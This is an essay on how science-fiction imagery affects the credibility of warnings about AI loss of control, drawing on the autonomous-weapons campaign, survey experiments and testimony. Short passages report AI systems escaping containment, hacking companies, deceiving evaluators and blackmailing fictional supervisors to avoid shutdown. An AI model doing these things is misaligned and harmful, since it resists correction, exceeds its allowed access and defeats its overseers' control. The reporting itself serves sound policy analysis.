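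Huang's view is also less absolute than his slogans. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him on the same podcast conceding that people who warn about AI say many "very sensible things". Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China* reports that he told an event in London that the two countries must work together because AI would be "powerful and potentially dangerous".

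### Four charges in one phrase

When people call loss of control science fiction, they may mean that it is impossible, far off, unsupported by evidence or embarrassing to discuss. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

Someone who thinks such a risk is impossible should be able to name the step that can't happen. The Fox News writer tries to do this by saying that almost every fictional AI runs on energy and materials that don't exist. That is a fair objection to the liquid-metal assassin in *Terminator 2*, but the software that worries researchers runs on ordinary chips and electricity. One working example would refute the claim of impossibility. The human brain is a partial example, since it shows that a physical object can be generally intelligent, though it doesn't show how much further a machine could go.

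Huang can sound as if he is making this charge, but he is claiming that a "God AI", which would master human language, genomes, proteins and physics, is far off. He says that no researcher has any reasonable ability to create one, though he also guessed that it would arrive someday, on "biblical" or "galactic" timescales. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* makes a similar claim, that present systems are too primitive and need too much help for people to lose control of them.

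Measurements of how quickly AI systems are improving, and of how much they can do without help, would be better evidence of the risk than predictions from the industry, though those predictions have become striking. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Two months later Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both men work for companies that benefit when people think AI is powerful, although neither company obviously gains from frightening its regulators. An official would also need to know how long preparation takes. If it takes five years to pass a law and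 enforce it, officials facing a danger ten years away have only five years before they must start.

Events have weakened the charge that there is no evidence more than any other charge. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes Huang saying that the fears are "not grounded on science". But Veiga reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had acted beyond the tasks they were given. TVW adds that some models broke out of containment during testing and hacked real companies, while others, in controlled simulations, tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown. Researchers designed those simulations, and people remained in control afterwards. So the incidents are evidence that AI systems will sometimes do what the argument predicts, but not that they could do it on a scale nobody could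 reverse.

Better evidence could still favour the sceptics. The argument would look considerably weaker if capable systems repeatedly had a real chance to evade shutdown, had no sign that they were in a test, and let people switch them off anyway. Huang's demand that a scenario materialize first is too strict, because a law would be no use once people had permanently lost control.

Whether the subject is embarrassing depends on how other people react, so no discovery about AI can settle it. The relevant evidence is what happens to officials who raise it, such as whether colleagues join them and whether voters or reporters laugh. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard former AI company insiders testify that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't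 say how big the risk was. A council member could reasonably have left the hearing less afraid of looking foolish but with no better idea of the odds.

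## How campaigners got autonomous weapons taken seriously despite the films

Autonomous weapons are the best-documented case of a subject losing its reputation for being embarrassing, and they lost it while audiences still remembered the Terminator. In the late 2000s, disarmament organisations avoided the subject because it sounded too much like a film. By May 2014, governments were discussing it at the United Nations in Geneva. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

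The political scientist Charli Carpenter examined the early part of this change in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*. She asked how science fiction had affected the campaign against autonomous weapons and how campaigners had responded.

### What Carpenter studied

Scholars had often claimed that popular culture influences world politics, but Carpenter noticed that they rarely checked the claim by observing the people involved. She interviewed advocates, attended campaign events and analysed what people wrote about the weapons.

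Carpenter calls the result a plausibility probe, a study of whether an idea fits one case well enough to deserve a stricter test. The description is fair, because most of the people she studied were campaigners and few were government officials. Campaigners can reliably report that they expected diplomats to laugh and changed their wording because of it, but they are much less reliable about whether the diplomats would have laughed. Campaigners who succeed also have some reason to credit their own strategy, and Carpenter had no comparison with a similar campaign that kept talking about the films and failed.

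Carpenter had run into a version of this problem three years earlier, in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), a blog post she wrote while looking for a theory. In it she tried out a list of popular culture's effects that Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann had drawn up for a book on Harry Potter and international relations. Popular culture can settle how decision-makers see an issue they know nothing about, or it can supply vaguer background knowledge. It can also give a policy metaphorical strength, which is the enabling effect, or prepare people for a political claim that resembles a familiar story. Carpenter thought a researcher could find the first two effects in how a speaker frames an argument, but would have to look for the enabling effect in the audience. She admitted that she didn't know how to tell the enabling effect from the fourth.

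By that test, interviews with campaigners are good evidence of how the films changed what campaigners said, but not of whether the films won over any officials.

### Why disarmament organisations stayed away

A few researchers were already warning about robot weapons. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, did so in the *Guardian* in 2007, and two years later he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. But Carpenter found that between 2007 and 2010 the established disarmament organisations avoided the issue because it seemed too much like science fiction.

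Her account of science-fictionalization draws on the article "Sovereignty and the UFO" (2008), in which the political scientists Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall asked why governments refuse to take unidentified flying objects seriously when so many people report seeing them. They argued that nobody has looked carefully enough to know whether the objects come from other planets, and that a taboo explains why. Modern states assume that only human beings can rule, so Wendt and Duvall thought a state can't easily admit the possibility of a more powerful visitor. The taboo also sustains itself. A scientist who proposes a study looks foolish, so the study never happens, and the lack of findings seems to justify the ridicule.

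Fear of ridicule could have had the same disabling effect on work on autonomous weapons as it had on the study of flying saucers. An organisation that expects diplomats to laugh won't pay anyone to collect evidence, and without evidence it has nothing to show the diplomats. But anyone who wanted evidence about autonomous weapons knew where to look, because governments were funding research on military robots and didn't much hide it.

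The organisations may also have had a better reason for staying away. In 2008 many of them were finishing a treaty to ban cluster munitions, which had already killed and maimed a great many civilians, and survivors could tell diplomats what had happened to them. No one could give similar testimony about autonomous weapons, because no army had used them. When a disarmament worker called them science fiction, she might have meant that the subject was embarrassing, or only that the weapons had no victims yet. Interviews conducted years later can't fully establish which she meant. This matters because evidence of harm would answer the objection that there were no victims, but might not make the subject less embarrassing.

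### Drones, sentry guns and a human rights report

Much of the evidence that emerged concerned drones that people flew and fired remotely, rather than autonomous weapons. Around 2010 the United States was killing people in Pakistan and Yemen with these drones, and human rights organisations were trying to count the civilians among the dead. The casualties made robotic warfare an ordinary subject for humanitarian organisations, which naturally asked what would happen when there was no pilot. Weapons research suggested that someone was working on such weapons. In Carpenter's account, the drone casualties and the research gave the issue its present-day substance.

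In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the world's largest human rights organisations, published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The report argued that fully autonomous weapons might be only decades away, citing existing machines such as the sentry robots South Korea had built to watch its border with the North. Its objections were legal and practical. A machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or judge whether the military advantage of an attack justified the harm to civilians. If a machine killed the wrong people, it would be unclear whom to hold responsible.

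None of these objections depends on a machine wanting anything or disobeying. Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which made it harder to dismiss the subject as imaginary.

A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. That November, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held the Geneva meeting six months later.

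The campaigners' part in this is called de-science-fictionalization. They shift listeners' attention from future machines to present ones, and from what a machine might decide to what the law requires of the people who deploy it. They are still doing this. Before a conference in November 2026, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International said that autonomous weapons "are no longer a hypothetical future threat", in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

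It is hard to say how much of the result the method explains, because within about two years drones also became a scandal, Human Rights Watch took up the issue and the Pentagon wrote a policy. Carpenter's earlier research examined how issues get onto advocacy organisations' agendas and why many never do. In light of that research, Human Rights Watch's decision to take part may have mattered more than anything it said about films. When such an organisation adopts an issue, smaller ones risk much less by following. Careful wording might have achieved nothing in 2008, when nobody of comparable standing was using it.

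### "Armed robots" and "killer robots"

The campaigners disagreed about what language to use. Article 36, a small British organisation named after a legal rule requiring states to review new weapons, called for a ban some months before Human Rights Watch did. It titled its statement "Ban Autonomous Armed Robots" and generally avoided the language of films. Human Rights Watch put "killer robots" in the subtitle of its report. According to Carpenter, this gained a great deal of attention, and newspapers illustrated the story with pictures of the Terminator.

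Campaigners could reasonably disagree about whether that was a good trade. A small, little-known organisation needs attention, but it has little reputation to fall back on if readers find it silly. Human Rights Watch risked less with a lurid subtitle because journalists and diplomats already knew it for sober reports on prisons and wars. In a separate survey, Young and Carpenter tested whether the label itself changes what people think of a ban.

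In her Duck of Minerva post, Carpenter said that the media and independent bloggers, rather than the campaigners, did most of the "sci-fi framing". The headlines in her bibliography support this claim. *The Economist* ran "Terminator or Robocop?" in 2013, and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the Geneva meeting under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". But the bibliography also lists two pieces by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's website in February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas. "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" came out in the week before the Geneva meeting. So the campaigners themselves sometimes used the films, at least after diplomatic talks on the subject had been scheduled.

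Article 36's plainer vocabulary lasted too. The organisation promoted "meaningful human control" as a name for what a treaty should protect, and the coalition now wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Diplomats can put "meaningful human control" into a draft treaty and argue about what it means, which they could hardly do with "killer robot". The two organisations belonged to the same coalition, so Article 36 could supply language for a treaty while the other attracted attention.

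Science-fiction imagery persisted in coverage of autonomous weapons. In November 2026, Anews still told its readers that the term may make them think of a robot soldier, then explained that what matters is how a weapon selects its targets, not its shape. The same month, the website JusticeInfo published Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026) with a stock picture whose file name is "killer-robots-army". Since 163 states voted for negotiations while editors were still choosing such pictures, officials can be persuaded to act even while the imagery persists, though it might have slowed them down.

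### Jokes between opponents

In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made a parody of *Terminator 2* in a personal capacity and posted it on Lawfare, a blog about law and national security. He was arguing there with several legal scholars, including Benjamin Wittes and Matthew Waxman, about who had the burden of proof. Malinowski thought governments should have to show that autonomous weapons were safe enough. His opponents thought such weapons might even spare civilians, and that nobody should rule them out in advance. The video doesn't seem to have hurt his standing, since by July President Obama had nominated him for a senior post at the State Department.

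Carpenter first sketched the idea of science fiction as what she calls a social lubricant in her post about the video. She suggested that its silliness could calm an argument that might otherwise have turned ugly, by letting people who disagreed about matters of life and death laugh at the same references and feel that they belonged to the same group. She found nothing like this on Nexon and Neumann's list and asked readers to suggest a funny name for it. By 2016 she had included it in her account of the campaign, in which fiction eased relations between campaigners and the people they were trying to persuade or defeat.

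The giggle factor also involves laughter, but it has the opposite result. The difference is probably whether the people laughing have already agreed to discuss the subject. Malinowski's opponents had written long legal arguments about autonomous weapons and would go on doing so whether or not the video was funny. When Nils Melzer opened his slides in Geneva with a picture from *Terminator 2*, he was speaking to delegates whose governments had sent them there for the week. Neither audience could use a joke as an excuse to drop the subject. But a joke could give that excuse to a disarmament worker in 2008 deciding which of a dozen issues to spend her budget on, or to a busy legislator meeting a researcher in her office.

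This would explain how the same films could keep the issue off the agenda before 2010 but do little harm, or even some good, a few years later. This explanation is a guess about timing, and it fits one case. Carpenter observed the jokes among people who had chosen to take part, so she was unlikely to see anyone a joke had driven away.

### Where the treaty talks stood in late 2026

Governments came to take the subject seriously, but more than a decade of talks in Geneva did not produce a treaty. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed in early September on a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards treaty talks. Campaigners hoped that the convention's review conference in November, held only every five years, would start the negotiations.

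Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea had voted against the resolution in October.

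Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that on the last night of the talks, supporters of a treaty first gave up their demand for a "protocol", the convention's name for a binding agreement. At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and he predictably calls the outcome a failure, but the wording is not in dispute. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes the same mandate more favourably. A group of government experts has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, and Izumi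 Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the way to a binding treaty was "still open".

In Løvold's account, the delegates fought over legal force, and nobody dismissed the weapons as imaginary. The Los Angeles Times attributes the dispute to Russia, the United States and other leading developers wanting more freedom to build them. A government that wants to build a weapon believes it can exist. De-science-fictionalization helped campaigners get the weapons taken seriously, but a change of wording was unlikely to overcome these states' interest in building them. Arguably, the same progress in military AI that made the warnings credible also gave powerful states more to lose from a ban.

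### The worry that campaigners left out

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and another founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says that campaigners deliberately left out the "Skynet" worry. This was sensible, because a weapon that kills the wrong people while following its instructions is bad enough to justify a ban. The campaigners lost little by dropping the part of their case that sounded most fantastic, and their opponents could have spent every meeting on it if they had kept it.

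People who warn about loss of control can't copy this approach, because their subject is the worry that Asaro's colleagues left out. They can drop the androids and the hatred of humanity, but they still have to describe a machine that people can't switch off.

Advocates could talk mainly about a nearer problem, such as AI agents that break into other companies' systems, and leave the larger danger for later. Officials who accept the nearer problem will then write laws to fit it, and those laws may not help with the larger one. For example, if the treaty talks produced a rule that a person must approve every strike, it could save many lives in wars but would have no bearing on an AI system in a company's data centre. Similarly, product liability is little use if nobody can undo the harm. Advocates who choose this route need some reason to think that the first law will make the second easier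 to pass. The history of autonomous weapons doesn't provide one, since the campaigners never returned to the part they had left out.

Human Rights Watch's way of arguing from existing machines to future ones is more promising to borrow. Advocates now have the Hugging Face break-in, much as *Losing Humanity* had its sentry robots, but their inference is longer. A sentry robot becomes an autonomous weapon once an army lets it take a decision that a soldier used to take. The break-in doesn't show that an AI system could defeat a serious attempt to stop it, so a sceptical official could accept every fact about what happened in July 2026 and still reject the advocates' conclusion. An official who accepted the facts about sentry robots in 2012 had much less room to reject Human Rights Watch's conclusion.

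The campaigners' decision may also have made it harder for people who warn about loss of control of AI to be taken seriously. If a respected organisation tells diplomats that its concern is real weapons and not Skynet, some of them will conclude that Skynet is the foolish version of the concern. Carpenter's interviews could not show whether this happened, because she was asking how campaigners protected their own issue, not whether they harmed someone else's.

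By late 2026 autonomous weapons and loss of control were less strictly separated. The Los Angeles Times called the Geneva result the latest failure to restrain AI at a time when experts were warning about systems that break out of human control. It also quoted Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on both subjects, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons. These remarks by journalists and campaigners show that it has become easier to mention the two subjects together, but they are not evidence that the delegates in Geneva have come to take loss of control seriously.

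The slow pace of the weapons talks should worry advocates more than the pictures do. About seven years passed between Sharkey's article and the first meeting in Geneva, and twelve years after that there was still no binding rule, even though the campaigners had left out the least believable claim. Tegmark complained that states had now agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years would need officials to act several times faster on a stranger claim.

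## What survey experiments show about film images and labels

Researchers have tested the phrase "killer robots" for autonomous weapons, reminders of films, and pictures of Skynet in three surveys of about 4,000 Americans altogether. None of these clearly changed average opinion on its own, although pictures may make a written warning somewhat stronger. All three surveys took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they measured opinions of weapons or AI, not trust in whoever gave the warning.

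### The "killer robots" label

Around the time the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics". Carpenter replied that the "killer robots" label could be a scare tactic only if it scared people, and she tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens. Her first question was about letting machines choose targets. Half the sample read a version in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". Her second question was about the campaign for a ban, which half saw under its own name and half as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She reported on Duck of Minerva that the answers hardly differed between wordings, and that nearly 40 percent of the sample strongly opposed such weapons.

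With 500 people on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points when opinion is evenly split. The survey would probably have detected a label that persuaded 10 percent of the public, but it could easily have missed one that persuaded 3 percent. An unchanged average can also hide opposite reactions, as it would if "killer robots" frightened fifty people and led fifty others to dismiss the issue. One reader of Carpenter's post worried that such comic-book language would make the issue easy to belittle, and she answered that she had wanted to test that possibility too.

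The survey is better evidence against the idea that only people who know little about weapons oppose autonomous ones. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) noted that military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. A sample of 1,000 can't include many active-duty troops, so their exact ranking is unreliable. But if opposition came mainly from watching films, people with military experience would probably be less opposed than everyone else.

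### Reminding people of the films

Young and Carpenter tested the effect of films more directly in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018). They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested the "killer robots" label again. They report in their Good Authority summary that neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

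People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter did not control who watched what, so the link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The films may have turned people against the weapons, or people who already distrusted machines may have enjoyed films in which machines go wrong.

The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers is better evidence, since the researchers controlled which half of the sample got the film questions first. But it appeared only among the most devoted viewers, a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough small groups will find an effect in one by chance. The way Young and Carpenter identified heavy viewers could also have distorted the result. Half of the sample listed the films they had seen only after giving their opinion of the weapons,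 and someone who has just objected to killer robots may remember more films about them.

When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that the weapons probably worry people more than the films do. This is plausible, although people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

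In other surveys, the link between science fiction and opposition disappears or reverses. In *Artists or art thieves* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of them. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier survey about AI in general, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found no overall link. They interviewed 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, and science fiction viewing did not predict how support changed between the two interviews.

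Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among regular viewers, the researchers estimated later support for AI at 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 4 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, and at 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people may find menacing machines more interesting to talk about than friendly ones. Among people who regularly followed technology news, however, science-fiction fans were more supportive of AI than people who never watched science fiction. Together, these combinations explained less than one additional percent of the variation in people's answers. A speaker can therefore infer very little from an official's love of science fiction about how that official will take a warning about AI.

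### Pictures of Skynet

The March 2020 survey also contained the most relevant experiment so far, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They gave all 1,936 people a short definition of AI, then randomly assigned each person to see one of four sets of pictures and to read a text about AI's dangers, a text about its benefits, both or neither. The text about dangers said that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and the text about benefits said that it could solve many of the world's problems.

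One set of pictures showed an Amazon Echo speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri assistant. Another showed two friendly robots, and a third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The remaining group saw no pictures. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

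| Text | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 469 | 2.50 |
| Benefits | 504 | 2.59 |
| Dangers | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The only significant difference is between the benefits and dangers groups. Bingaman and colleagues put it at 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), although their published averages imply a difference nearer 0.2. Either figure is small. The paper also gives an overall average of 2.65, which can't be right because it is higher than every group's average. Brewer and colleagues later reported 2.53 for the same survey, which is consistent with the group averages.

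The pictures made no clear difference by themselves. If pictures had no effect, differences as large as those between the four picture groups would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = .25). Their effect seemed to depend on the text beside them (p = .01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about benefits and saw the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who read about dangers and saw Skynet and Ultron.

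That gap of 0.48 points, or about 0.57 standard deviations, is between the highest and lowest averages from sixteen combinations of text and pictures, each tested on only about 120 people. An average based on 120 people is typically off by about 0.08 points. Even if neither the texts nor the pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of sixteen such averages would differ by about 0.29 points by chance. The observed gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but it exaggerates the effect of the pictures because it compares the two most extreme groups, which also read different texts.

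Comparing people who read the same warning is more useful. The average for everyone who read about dangers was 2.41, so if those who also saw Skynet averaged 2.22, the others must have averaged a little under 2.5. Seeing the film images was therefore associated with a further drop of roughly a quarter of a point, or somewhat less than 0.3 standard deviations. This estimate is rough and is based on the lowest-scoring of the sixteen groups, so the true effect is probably smaller.

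The direction of this difference is still more consistent with skluug's view that the films help people grasp the danger than with Piper's fear of ridicule. If Skynet had made the warning look ridiculous, people who saw it should have become more relaxed about AI, but they became less supportive. This isn't a strong test of Piper's fear, though, because the warning came from an anonymous "some say", which left no speaker to look foolish.

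The questions also did not closely match the decisions officials face. The University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, reports that most people supported developing AI and few wanted to ban it, but a majority wanted regulation. The experiment's score did not include views on regulation. Someone who saw Skynet and decided that AI needed strict testing could have kept supporting its development, with no change in their score.

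### What brings the Terminator to mind

Brewer and colleagues counted what people in the March 2020 survey said first came to mind about AI. The most common answer was "robots", from 554 people. About 11 percent of the sample mentioned science fiction of some kind, but only 35 of 1,936 people named the Terminator or Skynet without prompting. After allowing for people's backgrounds, those who mentioned science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than others.

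The films are much more prominent when people imagine AI going badly. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and asked each to describe a very negative future. The Terminator was the first image for many of them. About a third used a film as shorthand and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Three quarters of the students said they didn't like science fiction. The students rarely treated the films as forecasts, but they often thought milder versions of the same problems might be real.

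The Hungarian interviews covered only sixty students in one city, so they can't show how common this is, and an American survey isn't a fair comparison. Still, the contrast makes sense. An official who hears a warning about loss of control is imagining a bad future, as the students were, so the Terminator is probably more likely to occur to her than the 35 answers suggest. Some of the effect that people blame on the label "killer robots" may have occurred before anyone used it, and the phrase can't add much to a picture the listener has already formed.

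### Longer messages and later surveys

Descriptions of circumstances seem to affect opinion more than labels do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when he presented the weapons as more necessary, and he defended the result on Duck of Minerva (2016). Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that he would have objected if she had described weapons that "turned on their masters". She wanted survey questions to be as matter-of-fact as possible. Such questions are good for finding out what people already think, but testing how Skynet affects people's response to a warning requires showing it to them.

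A larger study, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, tested longer messages. The analysis covered Americans surveyed in May 2024, of whom 877 read a mock news article about the risks of AI, 829 read one about its benefits, and 1,330 read only a definition. Each article was about 400 words long, whereas Bingaman and colleagues had used a single sentence. On scales from 1 to 7, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 and did not reduce demand for regulation.

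These effects are larger than those of 2020, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no such rule for people who had no article to read, so those left in the article groups may have been more patient than the rest, as well as better informed about the risks. The figures of 0.67 and 0.24 also appear as the results for a different question, about whether benefits outweigh risks, so one pair may be a printing error. The article about risks covered jobs, surveillance, medical errors and schools, so the result is evidence that people will respond to a detailed warning about AI, but not that they will respond to one about loss of control.

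Fiction can also have more effect when people get a whole story. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The experiments were not about AI, but they do suggest that a logo or a list of film titles has a weaker effect than a whole film. Most officials will have seen such films long before they hear a warning.

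FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how the conscious machines in films affect people's fears. The institute, which advises advocates on wording, found that some people in its focus groups and interviews expected AI to think for itself and "take over". They seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, although the loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. If people fear that AI will become conscious, as Skynet does, a speaker who tries to sound sober by denying that AI is conscious could persuade listeners that there is nothing to worry about.

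The focus groups had only 36 participants. The FrameWorks Institute also tested five definitions of AI on 250 people, and 21 percent said their understanding had changed. Everyone in that pilot read a definition, so the institute could not compare them with people who had read none. Its three main experiments were far larger, with 7,867 people, but they ran between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its methods supplement. They tested ways of explaining bias in AI, and the institute counts it as a success when people stop thinking about a takeover.

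Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) report in *Trust, experience, and innovation* that people's concern about AI varies with whether they have used a chatbot and with their general trust in science, which is a reason not to assume that the answers of March 2020 still hold. In two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about agreement among scientists raised their support for AI. A similar message might help a speaker warning about loss of control, but experts disagree about this danger, so she has no consensus to report.

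None of these later studies repeats the test with Skynet pictures, and the surveys and interviews with known dates all took place before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. As people learn more, the pictures might matter less, because people would have real events to reason from, or they might matter more, because a film that once looked silly could begin to look accurate.

### An experiment on legislative staff

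Soldiers were the closest group to an official audience in any of these surveys. Researchers still need to find out how a film reference affects an official's belief in the danger, trust in the speaker and willingness to act publicly. They could test this on legislative staff, who are easier to recruit than legislators and help decide who gets a meeting.

Each staffer would watch one of three versions of a four-minute recording in which a researcher explains why an AI system might resist shutdown. Her argument would be the same in all three. In the plain version, nobody would mention a film. In the second, the host would introduce her with a joke about Skynet, and in the third, she would bring up Skynet herself. If staff trusted her less after the host's joke than in the plain version, the association would be reducing their trust in her even though she hadn't raised it. If they trusted her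 even less when she brought up Skynet, they would also be judging her for mentioning it.

The staff would then explain the argument in their own words, and graders who don't know which version they read would mark the answers. The staff would also estimate the chance that people lose control of AI by 2050 and rate the researcher's judgment. The organisers would offer everyone a real follow-up briefing, because accepting a meeting takes more of a staffer's time than ticking a box. Finally, the staff would say whether they would advise their member to sign a statement about the danger. Half would read that signatories' names will be public, and half that they will stay confidential. If the Skynet joke reduces support only for the public statement, staff are afraid of embarrassment rather than sceptical of the argument.

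Piper's view predicts that the versions that mention Skynet will lead to lower trust and fewer meetings, while skluug's predicts that they will lead to better explanations of the argument. The organisers could also make recordings about a pandemic, with and without a joke about *Contagion*, to test whether film references in general reduce trust in a speaker or only references to the Terminator do.

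The main practical difficulty is finding enough staff. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 percent threshold, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For an effect as small as the 0.17 between the texts of Bingaman and colleagues, that is about 540 people per version, or more than 1,600 in all. For an effect of 0.3 it is about 175 per version, or 525 in all. Several state legislatures together might supply the smaller number. An experiment of that size could still miss a modest loss of trust, so its organisers would have to report a null result cautiously.

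A recording that people watch alone also leaves out the giggle factor, because a staffer at her desk has nobody to laugh with or be embarrassed in front of. To test for it, the organisers would need to show the recording to some staff in small groups and arrange beforehand for one participant in half of the groups to laugh at the word "Skynet".

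## How officials use the films to set loss of control aside

In public, officials have usually mentioned the films to explain what they are not worried about. American lawmakers were already telling people not to judge AI by the movies in October 2017, when *Lawmakers* (Chuang, 2017) covered the subject for the Boston radio station WBUR. Officials who say this can mean that loss of control is far off, that it will not happen, or that other harms matter more.

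### "Light years away from SKYNET"

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan made the best-documented claim that the danger is far off. He was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had spent the previous two years running Project Maven, which used AI to process surveillance. At a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and capabilities on 12 March 2019, Senator Gary Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 116-502*, Shanahan replied that the algorithms Project Maven had fielded were "light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems". He added at once that the Pentagon had to start thinking about the policy implications.

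This was a modest claim about software that Shanahan called brittle, and he was well placed to make it because he had put that software into service himself. But he gave no date, and none of the witnesses estimated how fast the technology was moving, so a senator could not have turned his remark about light years into a forecast.

Seven years later the claim may still be true. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That report came out in February, before the Hugging Face break-in, and like Shanahan's claim it described the systems of its day. An official could truthfully repeat such a statement every year, even shortly before it became false. Treating it as a reason to wait would be a mistake, which Shanahan avoided.

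Peters had asked whether military systems might cross ethical lines, not about loss of control. Shanahan mentioned Skynet and autonomous weapons together, then spent the rest of his answer on weapons. He cited the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomy, its testing procedures and the law of war. He said other people seemed to think the worst case was a weapon with general intelligence, whereas he thought of "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning software that does one kind of task. Testing and the law of war are sensible answers to the fear that a weapon will hit the wrong target, but they have less to do with a system that resists shutdown.

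Another witness, Peter Highnam of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came closer to that problem without mentioning a film. He said an autonomous vehicle could cope better with unexpected conditions if engineers gave it the ability to adapt. But he warned that people who didn't understand how such a vehicle might fail should think hard before putting it on the street or in the air. Nobody mentioned Skynet again before the hearing ended, and the chairwoman, Joni Ernst, turned to "more mundane, everyday uses" of AI, such as accounting.

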